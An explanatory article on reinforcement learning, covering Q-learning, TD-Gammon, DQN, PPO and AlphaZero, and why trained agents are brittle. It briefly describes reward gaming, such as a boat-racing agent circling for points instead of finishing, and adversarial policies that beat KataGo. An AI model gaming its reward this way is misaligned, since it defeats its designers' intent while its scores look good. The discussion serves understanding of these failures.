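# How reinforcement learning trains AI systems by reward, and why the results are brittle

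## What reinforcement learning is and what it means for a trained system to be brittle

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and is then adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is one of the main branches of machine learning, which means fitting programs to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, control robots and steer high-altitude balloons, and it is now a standard stage in making the language models behind chatbots.

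Programs trained with reinforcement learning have beaten the best human players at Go and several other games. Some also fail in ways that look absurd to anyone who knows the task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but won most of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Systems that perform well but can fail like this are usually called brittle.

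### The loop of action and reward

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is the agent, and everything that responds to it is the environment. At each step, the agent observes at least part of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and the calculation of the reward, even if that calculation runs inside the same machine as the agent.

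One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, here a battery that is either high or low;
- a set of actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, such as the chance that a search drains a high battery to low;
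- a reward rule, here 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. Real agents often observe less than the full state. A single video frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so an agent that sees one frame at a time has to work from a history of observations.

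A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is what training tries to raise, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If an agent receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count. When γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the rewards never stop. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9.

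A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state, if it follows a given policy afterwards. In the example above, the three successive states have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the following state, and many learning methods are based on this relation.

Values matter because the action with the best immediate reward is often the wrong one. In an illustrative version of the can-collecting robot, a search brings 2 cans on average and waiting brings half a can. A search on a high battery drains it to low one time in five, a search on a low battery strands the robot one time in five, with a penalty of 3, and γ is 0.9. On a low battery, searching has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, while recharging earns nothing. Yet if the robot acts as well as possible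 from then on, recharging has a value of about 15.3 and searching about 15.0, so the best policy is to recharge when the battery is low.

### Scores instead of answers

Most machine learning is supervised learning. A person supplies a fixed set of examples, each paired with the correct answer, such as photographs of animals with the name of each animal. Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the answers, in the hope that it will also be right about new photographs.

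In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a score that depends entirely on the action it took, rather than the correct answer. Sutton and Barto call this feedback evaluative. They call the feedback in supervised learning instructive, because it is the same whatever the learner did. A photograph of a lynx is labelled "lynx" even if the learner guessed something else. If the robot waits and somebody brings it a can, it receives a reward of 1 but does not find out whether a search would have found four.

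The agent also learns from examples its own behaviour produces rather than from a fixed collection, and this difference is probably the more important one for brittleness. A chess agent that always opens with the same move sees many of the positions that follow from it and almost no others. As the policy changes, the data change too, so an improvement in one place can lead the agent away from positions where it is still weak. Training then has no data to correct the weakness, and the training score doesn't reveal it because the score comes from the same games.

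### Exploration and credit

An agent that only repeats what has worked will miss better actions it has hardly tried, but if it constantly tries new ones, it will lose reward on bad actions. The problem of exploration is how to balance the two.

Sutton and Barto tested how too little exploration hurts a learner, using a simple problem with one state and ten actions, each with a payoff that varies around a hidden average. They generated 2,000 such problems and allowed 1,000 choices on each. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the highest average payoff so far, found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of that action were poor and it never went back. Its average reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. A learner that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run and usually found the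 best action sooner. But it never stopped making random choices, so it could pick that action at most 91% of the time.

An agent that chooses actions at random is unlikely to find a reward that requires a long, specific sequence of actions. If the reward requires one particular sequence of ten actions, with ten options at each step, the agent will find it about once in ten billion attempts.

An agent that reaches the reward still has to work out which of its actions were responsible. This is called the credit assignment problem, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised it in 1961. A game of Go, for example, can last more than two hundred moves, with a single reward at the end. The crudest solution is to credit every move in a won game, including the blunders, and rely on a very large number of games to average out the luck.

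Better methods exist, but the problem remains open. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the difficulty to long tasks where feedback comes late and gives little indication of what caused it, which makes it hard to tell a lucky outcome from an earned one. They add that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a more recent proposal for crediting late outcomes to earlier steps, still lists rare, or sparse, rewards as a fundamental challenge.

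### What a neural network contributes

The can-collecting robot has two states, so a small table can hold its entire policy and value function. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions and Go roughly 10¹⁷², and an agent will only ever encounter a tiny fraction of them. For problems this large, a neural network replaces the table, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters that takes in an observation, such as a board position or the pixels of a screen, and outputs a probability for each action or an estimate of value. Because every observation passes through the same parameters, an adjustment made after one position also changes the output for similar ones. This lets an agent play sensibly in positions it has never seen, and Sutton and Barto tie the success of reinforcement learning on large problems to how appropriately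 it generalises in this way. The network also produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training, and a poor output can look much like a good one.

### Brittleness, and the average against the worst case

A system is brittle if it performs well in situations that arose in training but fails badly in others that a competent person would handle. For example, a chess program would be brittle if it won tournaments but gave away its queen whenever an opponent opened with an unusual pawn move. The definition needs the comparison with a person because otherwise a chess program would count as brittle for being unable to play draughts, which a person who had learned only chess could not play either.

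Pignatelli and colleagues also use "brittle" in a different sense, to mean that deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to the settings of the training run, so an algorithm can learn well with some settings and badly with others. This is a fault in the training process, and an agent can be brittle in use even if its training went smoothly.

Average-case performance, the usual measure of an agent, tends to hide brittleness. It weights the result in each situation by how often that situation occurs, while worst-case performance is the result in the situation where the agent does worst. An agent that succeeds in 999 of 1,000 equally common situations and fails completely in the last one has an average success rate of 99.9% and a worst-case rate of zero. The average is a fair guide to what users will experience if situations come up by chance, but the agent will lose every time to an opponent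 who can pick the situation and knows which one to pick.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected return, which is an average. Fixing the one bad situation in this example would raise that average by a tenth of a percentage point, so training rewards the fix very little.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a simple example of this choice. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that learns the game against one fixed, imperfect opponent and ends up with the best moves against that opponent. They compare it with a minimax player, which assumes the strongest possible replies. Both players work as intended, but they have different goals. The minimax player never enters a position from which it could lose, even if this opponent always blunders there. The learner does enter such positions and wins more games as a result, but a stronger opponent might beat it there.

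It takes experiments to find out whether improving a system's average performance eventually improves its worst-case performance too. There is a decent argument that it should, at least in games. Any weakness loses games once an opponent finds it, and an agent that trains against copies of itself, as KataGo does, will tend to find and remove the easy weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They concluded from its defeats that capability is not enough and that robustness needs separate effort. Two years later, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested several defences and still described good worst-case performance as an unsolved problem. The position for language models was less clear. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reported that training on human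 judgements of their answers seemed to improve average performance, but that the effect on worst-case behaviour was uncertain.

### Three ways to fail

A trained system can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations it met in training and those it meets in use. For example, a can-collecting robot trained on carpet might skid past the cans in a building with polished floors. Distribution shift can occur without anyone intending it, and the damage depends on how large the difference is and on what the network happens to do with unfamiliar observations.

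In other cases, someone chooses the input or the opponent to cause the failure, as happened to KataGo. The best-known tool for this is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. The change is usually so slight that a person would see no difference that matters. Wang and colleagues note that even image classifiers that match people on many ordinary pictures remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Those classifiers learn mostly from labelled pictures, so reward training cannot be the whole explanation of brittleness.

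A policy trained to tolerate random sensor errors may cope with nearly all the errors that occur by chance, yet still fail on one that an algorithm has chosen to make it fail. Random noise rarely produces the few errors that do the most harm, so errors chosen by an attacker are a much harder test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes its own method from earlier safety methods on this basis.

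The remaining possibility is that the reward was a poor measure of the task. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game, and in 2016 an agent in a boat-racing game circled for points instead of finishing the course. A small error in the reward can be enough to cause this kind of failure. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a penalty of 3 for a rescue makes recharging the best choice on a low battery. With a penalty of 1, the best policy is to keep searching until the battery dies, and someone has to rescue the robot after one in five low-battery searches. The agent solves the problem correctly in both cases, but the person who set the penalty at 1 underestimated how undesirable a rescue is.

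The return helps to tell these cases apart. It falls when the floor changes or an opponent sets a trap, so anyone recording it can see that something has gone wrong. When the reward is a poor measure, the return stays high, and only someone watching what the agent does will notice the failure. The cases overlap somewhat, since an attacker often succeeds by steering the agent into situations that were rare in training. Training on more varied situations can help an agent cope with a new floor, and possibly with some attacks, but it does not correct a faulty reward and may produce an agent that earns reward for the wrong behavior in more situations.

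## Learning what actions are worth, from backgammon to Atari (1950s to 2015)

An agent has to choose its actions long before it knows what return they will bring. One of the oldest solutions is to estimate the value of each action in each state, correct the estimates as rewards arrive, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. This approach produced a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best humans in the early 1990s and, two decades later, a single method that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen. It also contributes to brittleness, because experience only corrects the estimates for actions the agent has tried.

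### The law of effect and Bellman's equation

The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* traces reinforcement learning to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s studied how cats learn. His law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if the response brings satisfaction. This works well for a cat that presses a lever and gets food at once, but it helps less in a board game, where the result comes dozens of moves after the move that decided it.

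Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was a partial answer. It gave every position a score, then used the difference between the scores of successive positions to correct the earlier one. If a position scored well but led straight to one that scored badly, the program lowered the first position's score without waiting for the end of the game.

In the same decade the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the condition that correct values have to satisfy:

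Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The reward for that step is r, the next state is s′, and γ is the discount factor. The "max" is the highest value among the actions a′ available in the next state, and E is the average over everything that might happen next. For the can-collecting robot, recharging on a low battery earns no reward but leads to a high battery, where the best action is worth about 16.95. Recharging is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 16.95, or about 15.3.

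If an engineer knows all the transition and reward rules, a computer can find the correct values by starting with any numbers and repeatedly updating them with the right-hand side of the equation until they settle. Bellman called this family of methods dynamic programming. The computer needs no trial and error because the rules already specify what each action does.

### Learning from the next prediction

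Samuel's trick worked in his program, but nobody had a theory of why. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) supplied one by treating the trick as a general way of making predictions. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday to compare both forecasts with the weather, while a temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast.

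Learning from a later prediction can work better than waiting for the real outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a game in which a player reaches a new position that leads to a familiar one. The familiar position loses 90% of the time, but this time the player gets lucky and wins. A learner that uses only outcomes rates the new position as excellent, because its one example was a win. A temporal-difference learner rates it as poor, because it also uses past results from the familiar position. The poor rating is almost certainly more accurate.

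The argument depends on the familiar position having an accurate value. If that value is wrong, the learner copies the error back to the new position, and then to the positions before it. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping, and it is one of the causes of the instability described below.

Sutton also introduced a setting, λ (lambda), that controls how far back each correction reaches. A correction changes only the latest prediction when λ is 0, and changes all the predictions so far in the sequence equally when λ is 1. Values in between change recent predictions more than older ones.

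Sutton and Andrew Barto, who had worked together on these problems since the late 1970s, won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, in 2025. *Turing Award 2025*, a short history Chris Watkins wrote for the occasion, explains how he connected their work to Bellman's. He met Sutton at a workshop in 1987 and read a paper by Sutton, Barto and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole. The method worked, but it seemed unrelated to any existing theory. Watkins found the theory he wanted in a 1962 book on dynamic programming that his company's library happened to have. The book covered problems whose rules were all known, so he asked what an animal could learn if it lived inside the problem and saw only one state at a time.

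### Q-learning on three squares

His answer, in a 1989 doctoral thesis, was Q-learning. After every step, the agent adjusts one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The error, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct in each update. The right-hand side replaces the average in Bellman's equation with a single experience, so the agent does not need to know the rules.

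Suppose an agent walks through three squares in a row, A, B and C, and then reaches a goal. It receives a reward of 1 for moving from C to the goal and nothing before that. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every value starts at 0. The table gives the value of moving forward from each square.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
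| After 2 passes | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 passes | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 10 passes | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the agent learns nothing at A or B, because the next square still has a value of 0. At C it receives the reward, and C's value moves halfway from 0 to 1. On the second pass, C is already worth 0.5 when the agent leaves B, so B's value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. C's value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The reward's effect spreads back one square per pass, which can take a very long time in a task with thousands of steps between an action and its reward.

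Watkins sketched a proof that the values converge. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, pointed out a gap, and they published a corrected proof together in 1992. The proof applies when the agent stores a separate value for every action in every state, keeps trying all of them indefinitely, and shrinks its learning rate at a suitable pace.

### The square the agent never enters

Now add a side square, D, which the agent can reach from B. If the agent happens to go forward from B on its first two passes, going forward will have a value of 0.225 and stepping aside will still be at 0. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will then never enter D. Even after a million passes, the values of its actions there will stay at 0, whether the square contains a reward of 10 or a penalty of 10. In the agent's table, these untested 0s look the same as a 0 learned from experience.

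The usual remedy is to have the agent act at random some of the time. This would soon bring it to D, but it is less effective in larger problems. Watkins's history gives the example of a half-trained agent on a grid of 500 by 500 squares with a target and a "puddle" of negative rewards. The agent acts at random one time in ten, but still visits some squares much more than others. It has formed what he calls "path habits", which are routes it keeps following even though better ones exist. Setting the initial values too high would make the agent try everything, which is fine on a small grid but far too slow in a large problem. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is only half an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration.

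With a neural network, the value of D shifts whenever the agent learns about A, B or C, because all states share the network's parameters. If D looks like C, the network will probably give it a value near 1. This does not solve the problem, because that guess could be sensible or disastrous, and the agent can't tell which from its experience. Most squares in a large problem are like D, so the agent's performance depends heavily on how good these guesses are.

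### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, the guesses turned out to be very good. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes TD-Gammon, a program he developed at IBM. Backgammon has several hundred possible combinations of dice and moves at every turn, so a computer of the time could not search far ahead. TD-Gammon instead used a neural network to estimate the chances of four outcomes from a given position: a normal win or a gammon, which counts double, for either side.

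The network chose the moves for both players, which is called self-play. For each dice roll, it scored every legal move and took the best one. After each move, temporal-difference learning shifted its earlier estimates towards the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network began with random parameters, so it played terribly at first, and games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed enemy pieces, and after tens of thousands it learned subtler ideas.

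One version of TD-Gammon received only the positions of the pieces. After 200,000 games, it roughly equalled Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed descriptions of positions made TD-Gammon much stronger, and all the public versions included them. TD-Gammon therefore learned a lot from self-play but also relied on human knowledge.

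TD-Gammon lost to top human players by a shrinking margin. In 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games. In 1992, version 2.0, with more training and a short search, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. The encyclopedia entry *TD-Gammon* reports that the program trained on 1.5 million games and that the world champion beat it by only 8 points over 100 games in 1998. A few dozen games of backgammon involve a lot of luck, so these results can't show exactly how strong the program was. Robertie and another leading player, Kit Woolsey, also analysed its moves, and Woolsey thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own.

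Experts even changed how they opened the game. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means leaving a piece exposed on a valuable point in the hope of securing it next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two pieces at the back more highly. After Robertie published its analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments. By 1995, slotting had almost vanished from competition. The analysis came from TD-Gammon playing out each option thousands of times against itself, so it could have repeated the program's mistakes. The tournament results make this unlikely, at least for the openings.

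Tesauro found that the program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should have been too inaccurate for expert play. It still picked good moves because the positions it compared on any turn were very similar, so it misjudged them all by about the same amount and the errors mostly cancelled out. Its main weakness was the technical endgame, where players can calculate the right move.

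He also thought the dice were an important reason for the success, because they force the game into a wide variety of positions whatever the players prefer. He warned that in a game without chance, a program that trains against itself could explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a horrible strategy that appears to work because its opponent has the same blind spots. Researchers had already seen this problem in checkers and Go. To avoid it, he suggested adding randomness to the starting positions or the choice of moves.

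### Why the values can grow without limit

Early attempts to apply the same method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a widespread belief that the approach only worked in backgammon. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its value estimates get less accurate as training continues. Most researchers went back to simpler functions with better guarantees of convergence.

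Divergence can occur when a method combines three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the "deadly triad":

- bootstrapping, which uses the agent's own estimates as targets;
- function approximation, where states share parameters, as in a neural network;
- off-policy learning, where the data come from behaviour that differs from the policy the agent is learning about.

The textbook illustrates the danger with a small example. Two states share one parameter, w. The value of state X is w and the value of state Y is 2w. X always leads to Y, and there are no rewards, so the correct value of w is 0. Suppose w starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. After a step from X to Y, the target for X is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The error is 8, so w rises to 10.8. But this also raises Y's value to 21.6, so the next target for X is higher. Each update multiplies w by 1.08,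 and after a hundred updates w is about 22,000.

All three ingredients are necessary here. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the true return of 0 and w would shrink. With a separate entry for each state, X would settle at 18, which is wrong but finite. If the agent learned from whole episodes of its own behaviour, it would have to leave Y as often as it entered it. Assuming that leaving Y ends the episode with no reward, the update for that step would lower w by more than the update for the step from X had raised it. In the example, w keeps rising because the agent trains repeatedly on X but never corrects Y, whose value rises too because it depends on the same parameter.

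### DQN

Mnih and colleagues, at the London company DeepMind, used all three ingredients and got them to work. Their program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It received the screen, the score and a list of possible joystick actions, but no description of the game. A 2015 version extended the method to 49 games. It works as follows:

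1. The program converts the screen to grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It stacks the last four of these images so that the network can detect movement.
2. The network outputs a value for each available action, of which there are between 4 and 18. The agent takes the action with the highest value, or a random one. In the 2013 experiments it began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames.
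3. The agent repeats the action for a few frames and stores what happened in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
4. The program draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network to reduce the error in the Q-learning update for each.
5. In the 2015 version, a second copy of the network, called the target network, supplies the value of the next state. The program holds this copy fixed and replaces it with the current network at regular intervals.

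The replay memory breaks up long runs of nearly identical frames. It also keeps older experience in use when the policy changes. An agent that has come to prefer moving left still trains on frames from the right side of the screen, so it is less likely to forget how to play there. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's summary of the 2015 work, reports that switching off the memory severely worsened performance.

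A target network makes the target change less often as the estimate changes. In the example with X and Y, though, w would still keep growing. It would rise to 18 while the target stayed fixed, then to 32.4 after the next replacement, and so on. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their seven games, but they acknowledged that their method had no theoretical guarantee.

DQN also tended to overestimate the value of actions, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate will be 1 three times out of four and -1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. Double DQN, a variant from 2015, reduces this error by using one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value.

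### What the Atari scores mean

Atari games keep score in very different ways, so the developers put the results on a common scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is a skilled human:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The table applies this formula to the average scores from 2013. The human figures are an expert's median score after about two hours of play on each game.

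| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human in only three of the seven games, and the median of the last column is 53%. The average is much higher, at 143%, because a huge score in Breakout outweighs very weak play in Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues attribute the poor results to the need for long-term strategy in those games.

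The 2015 results were similar across a wider range of 49 games. The developers described DQN as comparable to a professional games tester across the full set, and it achieved more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull before earning any points, and random actions almost never produce this sequence.

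DQN's developers compared it with an earlier method that evolved a separate network for each game and relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that scored well. That method's developers could report only its best single game, because small disturbances would probably have ruined it. DQN played with 5% of its actions chosen at random, so it had to recover from those moves. This tested its robustness, but only mildly, because DQN always played the game it had trained on.

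Some design choices that made training easier also changed what DQN learned. During training, the program counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would work in all the games, but this meant the agent couldn't tell a large bonus from a small one. Repeating each action for four frames made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent, because they blinked in time with the skipped frames. The developers switched to three frames for that game.

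### Atari since DQN

It took another five years for an agent to master the weak games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, cites a 2020 agent that succeeded in a standard set of 57 Atari games. That agent, DeepMind's Agent57, scored above the human benchmark in every one. It learns a family of policies that differ in how much they explore and how far ahead they look, and a controller picks among them during training. Beating a human score on the original game is still a narrow achievement, and later experiments showed that Atari agents can fail when someone slightly alters the game or the pixels they see.

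More recent work has tried to automate the design of the learning rule itself. *Disco RL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that a computer discovered by trial and error. A second neural network replaces equations like the Q-learning update and determines how agents should change after each experience. Many agents train with this network at once, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the network so that they learn better. A version developed on the 57 Atari games also worked on two collections of unfamiliar games and tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The paper reports that the discovered rules beat or compete with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that they improve as the training environments become more numerous and varied. Although the learning rule carries over to new environments, an agent still has to train from scratch in each one.

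## How self-play and search produced programs that beat the best human players (2016 to 2019)

DQN chooses an action by comparing estimated values. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making each action more or less likely depending on how well it turned out. Programs trained with such methods and self-play beat top professionals at Go in 2016 and the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In board games, the programs also searched through possible moves. The wins encouraged a belief that an agent has no easy weaknesses left after millions of games against ever stronger copies of itself.

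### Making good actions more likely

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the oldest of these policy-gradient methods. The agent picks actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, waits for the return, and changes its parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

Later versions replace the return with the advantage, which is the return minus what the value function predicted. If every action in a game earns between 100 and 110 points, the raw returns make all of them look good. The advantage is positive only for actions that did better than expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual formula for the direction in which to move the parameters:

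g = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, A is the advantage, and E is the average over the actions the agent has tried. ∇ is the change in parameters that most quickly increases the quantity written after it.

Suppose an agent has two actions. Its network gives each one a number called a logit, and an action's probability rises as its logit increases relative to the other action's. Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The agent tries the first action and the advantage is 1. The formula gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first logit and −0.5 for the second. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the first action's probability rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

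The second action's probability has dropped to 0.27, although the agent has learned nothing new about it. A few lucky results from one action can therefore lead the agent to try a better one less often.

### What PPO's clipping adds

Collecting experience is slow, and using each batch for several updates would reduce how much is needed, but Schulman and colleagues report that this often ruins the policy by changing it too much. In the example, two more updates from the same single success would raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.82 and then to 0.87.

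Their method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, limits how far one batch can push the policy. It compares each action's new probability with its probability when the agent collected the data. If r is the new probability divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, making an action with a positive advantage more likely stops raising the objective once r reaches 1.2, which in the example is a probability of 0.6. For an action with a negative advantage, making it less likely stops raising the objective once r falls to 0.8. A single large step can still overshoot the limit, as the step to 0.73 did, so PPO takes many small ones. The "min" matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, it keeps the full penalty on a bad action that has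 become more likely.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three training runs on each. They scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clipping parameter ε set to 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping. The average without clipping was negative because of one task, Half-Cheetah, in which a simulated animal learns to run and the unclipped version did far worse than random.

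On Atari games, PPO's strengths were fast learning and simplicity more than its final level of play. It had the best average score over all of training in 30 of 49 games. Over the last 100 episodes, it led in only 19, while ACER, an older and more complicated method, led in 28.

### The same algorithm with a different seed

Three runs per task is few, because the same algorithm can produce very different agents. Training uses random numbers, all determined by a starting number called the seed, to set the network's first parameters and to choose actions. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that this variation makes published results hard to interpret.

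*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages could look like results from different algorithms. Yet none of the papers the researchers reviewed had used more than five seeds.

Suppose half of all runs of an algorithm get stuck at a score of 1,000 and the other half reach 4,000. If a researcher compares two groups of five runs, their averages will differ by 1,200 points or more about one time in three, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. The temptation to choose lucky runs makes such misleading differences more likely. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several code collections included a tool for finding the best random seed.

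Practice has improved since then. *Let's Play Again* (2019) reports that researchers often trained several agents with different seeds, though they could still introduce bias by choosing which ones to report. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google and the Canadian institute Mila recommended publishing an uncertainty range with every average, and supplied software to calculate it. But few laboratories can afford to train the most expensive systems five times, so many of the famous results below come from a single agent. Another seed might have produced an agent with different weaknesses.

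### Searching a game one visit at a time

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on each turn, so no computer can check every line of play. Chess programs handled a similar problem with evaluation rules that experts had written and refined over decades. According to *Learning to Play*, nobody managed to write rules that worked for Go.

The solution was to combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a small, carefully chosen part of the possible future. In AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, the network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, which serves as a proposal. The other is a value between −1 and 1, which predicts the result of the game. The search then repeats three steps:

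1. From the current position, follow the most promising moves until you reach a position the search has not examined yet.
2. Have the network evaluate that position.
3. Add the new value to the running average of every move on the way there.

Each repetition is one visit, and the number of visits before a move measures how much the program searches. In training, AlphaZero made 800 visits before each move. At the end of a search, it plays the move it visited most.

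The most promising move is the one with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus for exploration. Leaving out a constant that programs use to tune it, the bonus is:

P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is one more than the total number of visits so far. The bonus is larger for moves with a high P, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

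Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. For simplicity, every position after A has a value of 0.1 and every position after B has a value of 0.5. The search gives an unvisited move a value of 0. The first five visits go to A, because its high probability gives it a large bonus. The sixth goes to B, which turns out to have the higher value. After 100 visits, B has received 82 and A 18, so the search ranks B above A, the reverse of the network's ranking.

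But the search depends on the same network for its values. If the network had wrongly given the first position after B a value of −0.9, the search would not have returned to B until the 116th visit. More visits give a program more chances to find such a mistake, though even a long search can miss one that is serious enough.

Traditional chess programs assume that both players always choose the best move, so one badly wrong evaluation can determine which move the program plays. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) argues that averaging the network's evaluations of many positions lets many of its errors cancel out. But if the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, the average will be wrong too.

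### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero starts with random parameters and no knowledge of the game except its rules. It plays both sides of each game, using its network and a search to choose moves. For every position, it stores the share of the search's visits each move received and, once the game is over, who won. It then trains the network on these records and uses the updated network to play more games.

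The training reduces this quantity, known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the game's outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and v is the value the network predicted. In the second term, π is each move's share of the search visits and p is the probability the network gave that move. The sum covers all the moves, and the term is smallest when p matches π. The last term penalizes large parameters θ, and the constant c sets how strongly.

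For the two moves above, the network gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the search divided its visits 0.18 and 0.82. The second term is therefore 1.36, and it would drop to 0.47 if the network matched the search's split. If the player to move won and the network had predicted 0.1, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

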